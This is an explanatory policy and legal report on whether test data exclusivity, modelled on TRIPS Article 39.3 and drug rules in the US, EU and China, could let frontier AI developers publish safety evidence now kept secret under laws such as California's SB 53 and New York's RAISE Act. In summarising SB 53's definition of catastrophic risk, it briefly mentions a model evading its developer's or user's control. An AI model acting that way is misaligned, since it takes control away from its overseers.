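# Test data exclusivity as an alternative to keeping AI safety evidence secret

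## What safety evidence is, and two ways to protect its value

Test data exclusivity bars a regulator, for a fixed period, from using one company's submitted test data to approve another company's product without the first company's consent. Governments apply it mainly to products such as medicines and pesticides, which companies must prove safe through expensive testing before selling them. Article 39.3 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on intellectual property, covers the same subject. Exclusivity is an alternative to the more familiar protection of having the regulator keep the data secret. Developers of advanced AI systems keep much of their safety testing confidential, and it is an open question whether exclusivity could protect them enough for them to disclose it.

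### One product, two sellers

Suppose company A wants to sell a new weedkiller. The regulator requires studies of its effects on farm workers and wildlife, so A spends four years and $20 million on them and wins approval. Company B then applies to sell the same chemical and wants the regulator to rely on A's studies, which apply equally to B's product. If the regulator agrees, B has $20 million less to recover and can undercut A. A company that expects this may test less or never bring the product to market.

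A is the originator, the company that produced the evidence and submitted it first. B is a later applicant, which seeks approval after A and wants to rely on what A filed. Reliance means meeting one's own duty to prove safety by pointing to evidence that someone else produced. The studies are A's safety evidence, a term that covers all the tests, results, analyses and arguments a developer offers to show that a product is acceptably safe.

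A can ask the regulator to keep its studies secret. B then cannot copy them into its own application, but a toxicologist also cannot check them, and a farm worker's doctor cannot look up a dose. The usual legal basis is trade secret law. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A's studies fit that definition for as long as B would have to pay to reproduce them.

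A can instead ask for exclusivity. The regulator can then publish all of A's evidence, and B can read it, but B cannot rely on it to win approval during the term (ten years, say). B must run its own studies, get A's permission or wait for the term to end.

Secrecy does not reliably stop a regulator from relying on one company's evidence to approve a competitor's product. A regulator that holds A's studies can use them to approve B's identical weedkiller without showing them to B. A would then lose its head start even though its studies stayed secret. A legislature can restrict who may read the evidence (secrecy), which applications the regulator may use it to support (exclusivity), both or neither.

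Exclusivity permits publication but does not require it. A statute that bars B from relying on A's file for ten years, but has no clause on publication, leaves the file as closed as it was before. A drafter who wants the evidence made public has to add a separate duty to publish. Exclusivity removes one objection to that duty, that publication would give B a free approval.

Test data exclusivity does not prevent know-how leakage, which is a rival's technical learning from published evidence, whether or not the rival ever relies on that evidence before a regulator. In the weedkiller case, little know-how leaks, because a study of poisoned fish teaches B almost nothing about making or selling the chemical. An AI developer's safety tests may well teach a rival more.

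### What AI developers write down, and who reads it

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, already produce a lot of safety evidence. The best-known form is the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a new model to report what it tested and what it found. The card is based on evaluation results, which are scores and transcripts from tests of, for example, whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or can break into a computer network without help. In a risk report, the developer uses such results to judge how much danger its models pose, given the safeguards around them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with each claim tied to its supporting evidence. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

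Fewer people see the more detailed safety evidence. Anyone can read a system card. Outside evaluators and government testing institutes see more, usually under confidentiality agreements. The complete test questions, the raw transcripts and the techniques staff use to get a model's best performance mostly stay inside the company. Companies have reasons besides competition for withholding this material. Once a test set is public, its answers can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and a transcript in which a model gives sound advice on a weapon is itself dangerous.

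The public therefore gets the developer's own account of its results and can seldom check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled industry norms for transparency. It recommended that policymakers both require companies to publish information about their systems and create ways for independent parties to verify safety claims.

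### What the law makes them publish

California acted on much of this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on January 1, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The statute, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

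A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report containing summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement. The act's transparency rules do not require a developer to publish the tests themselves or file them with the state, so most AI safety evidence in California stays private without anyone having to claim a trade secret.

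Some material goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

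A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The January version of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word and requires the same summaries in the transparency report. The confidential reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the deadline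 for reporting a critical incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York could expand publication requirements by regulation, which is the more useful difference for anyone who wants more evidence in public. The bill's last operative section lets the New York office make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would serve safety and transparency. One example is a duty to send the office the developer's framework, which suggests that the office would otherwise receive little. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower rulemaking power, which lets it accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's. Neither state has written a procedure for officials to contest a redaction, though reformers have proposed one.

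The European Union collects more safety evidence but publishes a smaller share of it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Anything the authorities obtain under Article 55 is covered by Article 78, which requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The exceptions come from the EU's trade secrets directive and cover such cases as whistleblowing.

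The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model reaches the market, a full report on the model's risks and safeguards. The public gets summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. EU officials can therefore read a full model report that outside researchers see only in summary, while California officials may have only the published page and some confidential summaries.

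None of these laws requires an official to approve a frontier model's safety evidence before the model is released. In the weedkiller case, B wanted a licence, and A's studies were valuable because a company could use them to get one. Developers cannot yet use AI safety evidence to get a similar approval, and an exclusivity rule would need some official decision to apply to.

The state rules may also change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted in late November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. Its original version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party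 auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it to displace only state laws weaker than its own terms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Stricter rules in California and New York would survive under that version.

### The unpublished White House framework

In Washington, even the testing rules are secret. An executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the White House had finished a voluntary framework for the reviews by early August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential and that neither the administration nor the companies had to release a review's results or disclose that it had taken place. OpenAI's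 chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

Officials planned to brief companies privately on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that firms outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Briefing only some companies is a problem for competition as well as for the public, since a company that does not know what reviewers look for can hardly know which tests to pay for. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, arguing that a rulebook restrains companies only if people outside them know the rules.

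The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It complains that the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis, or the companies involved (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

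The grounds for the refusal bear directly on exclusivity. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that worked from the government's letter and index. The office withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. To withhold it, the office cited national security, a 2015 statute on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It claimed the exemption for confidential commercial information only for 28 other records, which are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The office said the names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

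If that account is right, an exclusivity rule would not have led to the release of any of the pages. The framework is a government document, not a company's test data, and a customer list is valuable to a rival who wants those customers, regardless of what a regulator does with it.

### The reasons behind a claim of secrecy

The state laws allow redactions to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Exclusivity does not help with the first three, because a terrorist or a hacker does not need a regulator's approval. It is relevant only to trade secrets, which are a broad category. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), written while the state laws were still bills, lists system prompts, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability.

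He illustrates the difficulty with a developer that invents a highly efficient safety test. A competitor could reconstruct the test from its basic premise alone, so the developer lawfully redacts the entire procedure. The rival would run the test on its own models and keep the savings, and has no interest in citing the developer's results to anyone. This is know-how leakage, which exclusivity would not prevent. The opposite case is a long and costly set of trials by well-known methods. A rival would benefit mostly from not having to repeat the trials, provided that a regulator would accept the results for the rival's model, so a bar on reliance would protect nearly all of their value.

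Hattingh adds that a company may claim a trade secret on merely arguable grounds when its real motive is less respectable. Bad test results are embarrassing and could help someone who sues the company. Exclusivity would not make the company more willing to publish them, but it could no longer justify secrecy as the only way to protect the commercial value of its data.

Developers can thus label a redacted page "trade secret" out of quite different fears. Before writing a rule, a drafter has to separate these fears and work out which ones exclusivity would remove.

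## Reading Article 39.3 of the TRIPS Agreement

The first sentence of Article 39.3 requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect certain test data against "unfair commercial use". The second requires them to protect the same data against disclosure, but allows disclosure to protect the public or once a government has taken steps to protect the data against unfair commercial use. A bar on reliance looks like such a step, so the treaty seems to let a country replace secrecy with exclusivity. How far a country can do this depends on the meaning of "unfair commercial use", which the treaty does not define.

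### Which data the clause covers

A WTO member owes protection only to data that meet all five conditions in the first sentence of Article 39.3. First, the government must require the data before it will approve a product for sale. According to Correa's *Protection of Data Submitted for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals* (2002), data that a company volunteers, or files beyond what the rules demand, get no protection. Correa took part in the TRIPS negotiations and wrote for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, and he generally reads the duties narrowly. A government that approves a drug because another country has already done so, without requiring the data itself, owes no protection.

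Second, the product must be a pharmaceutical or an agricultural chemical. Third, it must use a "new chemical entity", another undefined term. Correa thinks a country may require the chemical to be new to the world or only new to its own regulator. He also thinks it may refuse protection for a new use, dose or combination of a known drug. Biologics, which are drugs made from living organisms, may not count as "chemical entities". They made up 13 of the 53 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2020, according to figures cited in *Avoiding the TRIPS Trap* (Ho, 2023).

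Fourth, the data must be undisclosed. Correa treats this as a question of fact, which a company cannot settle by stamping a page "confidential".

Fifth, producing the data must have taken "considerable effort". The treaty does not specify whether this means money, time or technical difficulty, or how much is enough. Correa concludes that a regulator may ask for proof of the effort. The Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups, wanted companies seeking exclusivity to reveal how much they had spent. The condition also shows that the clause rewards investment, since toxicology studies and clinical trials follow standard protocols and need not be inventive.

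However, Article 39.3 covers "test or other data", which Correa reads to include manufacturing methods when a regulator requires them. A file that qualifies for protection can therefore contain know-how as well as routine test results.

### The two duties and the public-protection exception

Ho argues that keeping test data secret is not enough to protect it against unfair commercial use, because the separate duty against disclosure would then be redundant. Article 39.3 sets no time limit on the duty against disclosure. Correa thinks it lasts until the information becomes known, though he thinks a country might set a maximum period.

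A government may disclose the data where "necessary to protect the public". Correa warns that a country pleading necessity at the WTO often carries a heavy burden of proof. Ho is more optimistic because the exception mentions neither life nor health, so she thinks it can cover money wasted on ineffective drugs as well as physical injury. She also points out that the negotiators dropped earlier draft wording that allowed disclosure only where it was indispensable for informing the public of a product's actual or potential danger.

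Ho finds further support in WTO rulings on similar language in other agreements. In a dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tires, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a measure can be necessary if it is likely to contribute materially to its aim, even when the benefit takes years to appear. By her argument, a government could publish the trial reports of every newly reviewed drug without waiting for signs of harm. No WTO panel had tested this when she wrote, and she advises cautious governments to satisfy the other exception as well.

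### How exclusivity can replace secrecy under the treaty

Suppose a country bars its regulator for ten years from relying on A's weedkiller studies to approve B's product. This prevents the commercial use that A most fears, even if the studies are public. Because the country has taken steps to protect the data against that use, it may publish them. A country without such a bar must protect the data in some other way, show that publication is necessary to protect the public, or keep the studies secret.

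Spina Ali (2018), in *TRIPS and disclosure of clinical information*, points out an apparent circularity. The first sentence of Article 39.3 already requires every member to protect the data against unfair commercial use. A member that does so would seem to qualify automatically for the exception to the duty of secrecy, and that duty would then have no legal effect.

Ho's account of the exception could resolve the difficulty, because publishing data creates risks that keeping them secret does not. A competitor could submit the published data as its own to a regulator in another country, or study them to develop a similar product faster (know-how leakage). A domestic bar on reliance prevents neither, so on this view a country that publishes the data has to do more to protect them than one that keeps them secret.

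The additional steps can be modest. Ho suggests discouraging use of the data abroad by releasing them for noncommercial use only and watermarking the pages so that a foreign regulator can recognize them. A government can also limit leaks of know-how by letting companies redact material that would help a rival develop a product. She does not think these measures have to be foolproof, because only complete secrecy could guarantee protection and the treaty clearly provides for some disclosure.

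Publication may still end A's protection in other countries. Those countries are required to protect only undisclosed data, and A's studies are no longer undisclosed once anyone can download them. Ho does not count the loss of exclusivity in a second country as unfair commercial use, so on her reading the publishing country has no duty to prevent it. A drafter needs to check where else an originator sells before assuming that ten years of exclusivity at home will fully compensate it for publication.

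In 2013 the biotechnology trade group BIO objected to an Australian draft report that recommended offering data exclusivity in return for publication of clinical trial data. According to Ho, BIO was concerned that this exchange would violate Article 39.3. The objection makes most sense if the article's first sentence already entitles companies to exclusivity, since a government could not then make exclusivity conditional on publication. The objection is weaker against a law that gives every originator exclusivity and separately requires publication.

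### The dispute over "unfair commercial use"

The regulator might approve B's weedkiller based on A's studies without anyone having stolen, leaked or lied about anything. Governments disagree about whether that approval involves an unfair commercial use of A's data.

The United States reads Article 39.3 as requiring data exclusivity. In a 1995 paper written for talks with Australia, the US Trade Representative's office argued that, for a set period, regulators may not use the data to support or review another company's application without the originator's consent. Any other reading, it wrote, would be "inconsistent with logic and the negotiating history". The European Union argued in 2001 that the only way to guarantee compliance was a period in which regulators do not rely on the data, and that members were free to choose its length. But it conceded that the clause did not, "from a prima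 facie reading, appear to impose data exclusivity".

The research-based drug industry argues that the clause would otherwise achieve very little, because governments seldom exploit test data commercially and the real danger is use by competitors. It also argues that it would be unfair for a competitor to benefit, without paying, from tests that another company paid for.

The African Group, India, Brazil, Thailand and other developing countries took the opposite view in a joint submission to the WTO in June 2001. They argued that Article 39 regulates unfair competition and does not require members to grant exclusive rights in test data. Many scholars agree, including Correa and Ho, and 't Hoen (2025) repeated the point in a presentation marking the treaty's thirtieth year. On this reading, a government must stop B from getting A's file by fraud or breach of confidence, and from passing off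 A's results as its own. The regulator may still consult A's file or note that the same chemical has already passed.

The wording gives this narrower reading some support. Ho argues that to "use" data ordinarily means to handle the information, and that a regulator does not do this when it relies only on the fact that A's product was approved. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in a 1999 case brought by Bayer. It held that Canada's exclusivity rule did not apply when the regulator compared a generic drug with the original on the market without examining the originator's file. The rule would have applied if the regulator had examined the file and relied on it. The court was interpreting Canadian law and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), so its decision is only an analogy for TRIPS.

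Correa adds that a regulator assessing a drug is not engaged in commerce. The EU replies that protecting registration data is a government function, and that the clause does not specify whose use it restricts. As for "unfair", Article 39.1 links the whole article to the Paris Convention, an older treaty on industrial property that prohibits competition "contrary to honest practices". Because ideas of honest practice differ between countries, Correa concludes that a country may treat free reliance as unfair but does not have to.

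A weakness of the narrower reading is that it might seem to make Article 39.3 redundant, since Article 39.2 already protects business secrets against dishonest acquisition and use. According to Ho, though, Article 39.3 also puts duties directly on governments and covers data that might not qualify as a trade secret.

A few scholars, including Basheer and Fellmeth as cited by Ho, take a middle position: B may rely on A's studies without consent but must pay. In 2001 the EU accepted that payment might be an alternative to exclusivity, but questioned whether it would be enough and insisted that it reflect the originator's investment. Ho argues that the treaty does not require payment, because the negotiators considered it and left it out. She accepts that a country may choose to require it, as the United States does for many pesticide data. If payment makes reliance fair, it should also count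 as a protective step that allows publication.

### What the negotiators left out

The drafts that Correa reproduces support the developing countries on the main point. Business groups from Europe, Japan and the United States asked that originators have exclusive use of their data for a reasonable period. A 1990 US proposal would have barred governments from using submitted trade secrets for the competitive benefit of anyone but the owner, unless the owner consented, was paid the reasonable value of the use, or had first had a reasonable period of exclusive use.

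India led the opposition. According to *The 13th Round*, India's group of developing countries argued that exclusivity was not intellectual property, would harm their generic drug industries, and would make it harder to get medicines to everyone.

The draft that ministers considered in Brussels in December 1990 still had wording that explicitly barred regulators from relying on the data to approve competing products for a reasonable time, generally at least five years. The passage was in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. The final treaty kept "unfair commercial use" and dropped the bar on reliance.

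The final text also added a second exception to secrecy. The Brussels draft, as Correa prints it, allowed disclosure only where necessary to protect the public. The final text also allows disclosure of data that are protected against unfair commercial use. The drafts do not show why the negotiators added this exception, but it lets a country replace secrecy with exclusivity without requiring it to disclose the data or grant exclusivity.

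NAFTA, which the United States, Canada and Mexico concluded in 1992, protects test data against disclosure in one paragraph, with almost the same two exceptions as Article 39.3. The next paragraph bars reliance on the data for a reasonable period, normally at least five years. Negotiators of the time could evidently write an exclusivity rule when they agreed on one.

The EU cited a commentator who gave a different explanation, that US negotiators gave up the explicit wording because everyone already understood protection against unfair commercial use to include a fixed period in which regulators could not rely on the data. This doesn't fit well with practice at the time. Correa reports that few countries then had exclusivity and that most let regulators use the first applicant's data to approve similar products. The international drug industry federation later asked for new WTO talks to adopt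 a ten-year exclusivity period, which would have been less urgent if the treaty had clearly guaranteed one.

Drafts have limited weight in treaty interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can confirm a reading or help resolve an ambiguity in the text. These drafts are good evidence that the members did not agree to compulsory exclusivity, but much weaker evidence of what lesser protection they did agree to.

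Buick (2019) found that most significant pharmaceutical markets had adopted exclusivity in law, even though the negotiators had rejected it and the meaning of the clause remained contested. Trade pressure was one reason for its spread. Australia introduced exclusivity in 1998 after the United States threatened it with sanctions, and later trade agreements brought it into the law of other countries.

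### The complaint against Argentina

A WTO ruling could have settled the question, and the United States came close to seeking one. In 2000 it complained that Argentina failed to protect undisclosed test data against unfair commercial use. Argentina had allowed a company to get approval by showing that a similar product already had approval or was on sale abroad. In 1997 the United States had imposed economic sanctions over Argentina's protection of confidential information.

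The two governments settled before any panel ruled. They notified the WTO in June 2002 and reserved their legal positions. According to a summary by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, they agreed to hold further talks on the progress of legislation in Argentina and to take remaining differences of interpretation through the WTO's dispute procedure. By 2010 neither had notified the WTO of any follow-up.

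No WTO ruling therefore supports either reading. The practical risk for a country that publishes test data is a complaint by another government, since companies cannot bring WTO cases. If the country loses, the panel recommends that it change its law. The country owes no damages for past violations, but it may face trade retaliation if it refuses to comply. Ho notes that the United States can also pressure a country through its annual Special 301 report on intellectual property, which need not identify a treaty violation.

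### What binds a government that publishes AI safety evidence

Article 39.3 does not apply to AI systems, because an AI model is neither a pharmaceutical nor an agricultural chemical and contains no chemical entity. Frontier developers also have no marketing approval to apply for yet. A government therefore does not need either of the clause's exceptions to publish AI safety evidence, and it owes AI developers no exclusivity under any reading of "unfair commercial use". A legislature that wants to offer exclusivity in exchange for publication would have to create it in domestic law, using Article 39.3 as a model. Extending the treaty would be slow. According to Ho, WTO members had amended TRIPS only once since 1994, and that amendment did not get the necessary ratifications until 2017.

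Article 39.2, on trade secrets, does apply to AI developers. Members must give people and companies a legal way to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using their secret information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must meet the usual definition of a trade secret. A footnote lists breach of contract and breach of confidence among the prohibited practices, and also covers third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the information had been obtained through such practices.

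A developer could invoke these protections against an employee who sold an unpublished testing method to a rival. They are a much weaker basis for challenging a law that requires disclosure. The footnote's examples are wrongs between commercial parties, and Article 39.1 assigns data submitted to governments to Article 39.3, which covers only drugs and farm chemicals. This structure suggests that TRIPS leaves governments free to make AI developers publish their safety evidence.

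Because the footnote's list is only a minimum, a developer could still claim a breach of confidence if officials accepted evidence under a promise of confidentiality and later published it. Drafters can avoid most of this argument by stating in the statute, before anyone files, exactly what the regulator will publish.

Some trade agreements give software more specific protection. Under Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, a member country may not require software owners in the other two to give access to their source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding, provided they have safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

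Most AI safety evidence falls outside this rule, because test results, risk reports and safety arguments are not source code. A requirement that a Canadian developer file its training or evaluation code before selling a model in the United States would be more likely to violate it. A regulator might call its review an examination, but a standing demand made of every developer is not obviously a "specific" examination. Where the exception does apply, it lets officials see the code but does not authorize them to publish it. The article does not address whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code.

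Investment treaties carry a separate risk. More than a thousand international agreements let foreign companies bring claims against governments that damage their investments, which Ho notes can include intellectual property. She raises the possibility of such a claim against Canada for releasing clinical data. A foreign AI developer could try the same argument against a publication rule without having to persuade its own government to start a WTO case. The defending country would face heavy legal costs even if it won.

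## Barring reliance for a fixed period: medicines

Governments disagree about whether Article 39.3 requires exclusivity, but the United States, the European Union and China have all adopted it for medicines. The 1984 US act that created it also contained a clause on releasing trial data. Medicines therefore give some evidence of whether regulators release trial data once exclusivity protects it.

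### How a generic drug gets approved

The originator of a new drug must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) full reports of the studies that show the drug is safe and effective, along with its composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The statute, as published on govinfo, the US government's document service, lets the maker of a generic copy file a much shorter application. The generic company names an approved drug and shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form (a tablet, say) and route into the body. The company must also describe how it will make the product, and its label must match the original's, with a few exceptions.

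The company must also prove bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the active ingredient into the bloodstream to the same extent and at the same rate as the original. In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take each product at different times while researchers measure the drug in their blood. The researchers compare peak concentration and total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration against time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's, and the FDA generally wants the whole 90% confidence interval for that ratio to lie between 80% and 125%. A ratio of 96% passes if the interval runs from 90% to 103% but fails if it runs from 78% to 118%, because the study has then not ruled out a ratio below 80%.

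A bioequivalence study does not show that the drug treats any disease. The FDA relies on the originator's trials for that, reasoning that the same substance at the same concentrations in the blood will have the same effects. The generic company never needs to see those trials, and the statute bars the FDA from requiring it to submit more than the listed items.

This route dates from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014), a generic company had to file a full application. Some companies could cite published studies, but many drugs had none, so companies had to prove the safety of a chemical that the FDA had already approved. Manufacturers often did not apply, even after the patents had expired. Congress gave them the shorter route and, in exchange, barred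 them from using it for a fixed period after the original drug's approval.

### What the US periods block

The main exclusivity period lasts five years and covers drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. During that time the FDA may not even accept a generic application that relies on the originator's data. Review can start only after the period ends, so the protection lasts longer in practice. If the FDA takes two years to review the generic, the originator has had seven years without that competitor.

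A generic company can apply after four years if it certifies that the originator's patents are invalid or that its product will not infringe them. If the originator then sues during the fifth year, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic until seven and a half years after it approved the original drug, unless a court resolves the patent dispute first or changes the period.

A company that improves a known drug can get three years of exclusivity if it conducted or sponsored new clinical trials that were essential to the approval. Studies of how the body absorbs the drug do not count. The FDA regards a trial as essential only if no other available data could have supported the approval. A company that can document paying at least half of a trial's cost counts as its sponsor. The exclusivity covers only the change that the trials supported, such as a new use or a switch to sale without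 a prescription. The FDA can review a generic application during the three years and give it a tentative approval that takes effect when they end.

Both periods also apply to applicants who file a fuller application but rely partly on another company's studies. Any applicant can avoid the bar by getting the originator's consent, which the statute calls a right of reference or use.

A 2009 law sets the period for biologics at twelve years, though an applicant that relies on the original product may file after four. The Obama administration proposed cutting the period to seven years, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

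None of these periods stops a later applicant that has run all the necessary trials itself. The Congressional Research Service calls this kind of protection data exclusivity and distinguishes it from marketing exclusivity, which keeps competitors out even if they have their own data. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of marketing exclusivity for the approved use. The distinction may make little difference to a small generic company that cannot afford a full set of trials.

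Repeating the trials may also be unethical. Erleada (apalutamide), a prostate cancer drug made by Janssen, won its first US approval based on a trial in 1,207 men. Those who took it typically went 40.5 months before their cancer spread or they died, compared with 16.2 months for those on a placebo. A competitor that repeated the trial would have to give hundreds of men a placebo even though doctors already knew the drug could delay the spread by two years.

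### The European periods and the 2026 reform

Under the rules that still govern new medicines in the EU, an originator gets eight years of data protection, during which a generic company may not refer to the originator's studies. The generic company can then apply for approval, but it must wait another two years before selling its product. The originator gets an eleventh year of protection from generic sales if, within the first eight, it wins approval for a new use that brings a significant clinical benefit.

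EU lawyers call the waiting time before sale "market protection". Despite the similar name, it differs from US marketing exclusivity because it delays generics that rely on the originator's file but lets a competitor sell a product approved on the competitor's own trials.

The EU has adopted its reform of these rules. The Council approved it on September 28, 2026, and the European Parliament on November 25, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). The EU published the legislation on December 3. It enters into force on December 23, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but the new periods will not apply until 24 months later, in December 2028.

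The reform keeps the eight years of data protection and cuts the standard market protection from two years to one. An originator can earn a second year of market protection if its medicine addresses an unmet medical need. It can also earn that same year for a medicine with a new active substance if it runs comparative trials, holds trials in several EU countries, and files its EU application no later than 90 days after the first one elsewhere. A beneficial new use can add one more year, up to a total of eleven.

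A company that develops a priority antibiotic can get a voucher for twelve more months of data protection, to use on that drug or another one. This raises the maximum to twelve years. According to the European Parliament's *Background note*, a company can use the voucher on another drug only in the fifth or sixth year of that drug's protection, and only if the drug's yearly EU sales have stayed within €490 million. HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026) describes a separate four-year period of data protection for finding a new use for an old medicine.

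The EU has thus made part of the term conditional on conduct it wants from companies, such as better trials and earlier European launches, but not on publishing the trial data. Medicines whose makers apply before December 2028 will keep the old periods, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

### One drug on two clocks

The FDA approved Erleada on February 14, 2018, and the European Commission authorized it on January 14, 2019. The dates below follow from the exclusivity rules alone, but Erleada's patents can keep generics off the market for longer.

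| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2018 | Approval; the five years begin | |
| January 14, 2019 | | Authorization; the eight years begin |
| February 14, 2022 | A generic company that challenges a patent may apply | |
| February 14, 2023 | Any generic company may apply | |
| August 14, 2025 | Approval may begin if Janssen sued over a patent in the fifth year and no court changed the date | |
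| January 14, 2027 | | A generic company may apply |
| January 14, 2029 | | Generics may go on sale |
| January 14, 2030 | | Generics may go on sale, if Janssen earned the extra year |

In September 2019, after a new trial, the FDA also approved Erleada for prostate cancer that has spread but still responds to hormone treatment. Three years of exclusivity for that use would have ended in September 2022, five months before the drug's own exclusivity, and so would have added no protection. The three-year period is worth more to a company that runs its new trials long after a drug's first approval.

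Erleada stays under the EU's old rules, but under the new ones, a drug with the same European dates would face generics from January 14, 2028, unless its maker earned an extension.

### China's rules

China proposed detailed exclusivity rules in March 2025 and has since replaced the draft with final ones. *China Releases Comprehensive Draft Data Exclusivity Rules for Comments* (Wong and Zhao, 2025) reports that the draft would give a new drug six years of exclusivity, and an improved drug or the first generic of a foreign medicine three. For a drug first approved abroad, the period would be shortened by the time its maker took to apply in China. For example, a new drug approved abroad in January 2022 would get four years instead of six if the Chinese regulator accepted its application in January 2024.

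China's regulator issued the final measures on May 15, 2026, and they took effect the same day. Wang reports in *China* that the final periods are three to six years and that the deduction for late applications was removed. The underlying regulation, quoted in CTILS's *At Long Last*, lets a later applicant win approval during the period if it submits data it obtained independently. China accepted a duty to protect test data when it joined the WTO but had no working rules to carry it out until 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move*.

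The Chinese measures protect only data that are not public. Ropes & Gray's *China's NMPA Issues Final Measures on Regulatory Data Protection* (2026) describes the protected data as complete, non-public data on manufacturing and clinical studies that the applicant obtained independently and used in China first. This appears to give a company a reason to keep its trial reports secret everywhere, because it could lose protection in China if they were published in Europe or the United States. A drafter who wants exclusivity to replace secrecy has to avoid this condition and protect evidence whether or not it is public.

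### The US disclosure clause

The Hatch-Waxman Act also added a disclosure clause, now 21 U.S.C. 355(l). (A failed drug reform bill of 1978 would have tied exclusivity to publication more closely.) The clause requires the FDA to release safety and effectiveness data on request once any of these events has occurred:

- the company has stopped seeking approval;
- the FDA has refused approval and the company has no appeals left;
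- the FDA has withdrawn its approval and the company has no appeals left;
- the FDA has decided that the product is not legally a "new drug";
- the first generic approval takes effect, or could have taken effect if anyone had applied.

Only the last of these normally applies to a successful drug, and it occurs after exclusivity has ended and any patents that block approval have expired or failed in court. The originator therefore has both secrecy and exclusivity while its drug is most valuable, then loses them at about the same time. If Congress had wanted exclusivity to replace secrecy, it could have required publication of the test data at approval, when doctors start to prescribe the drug.

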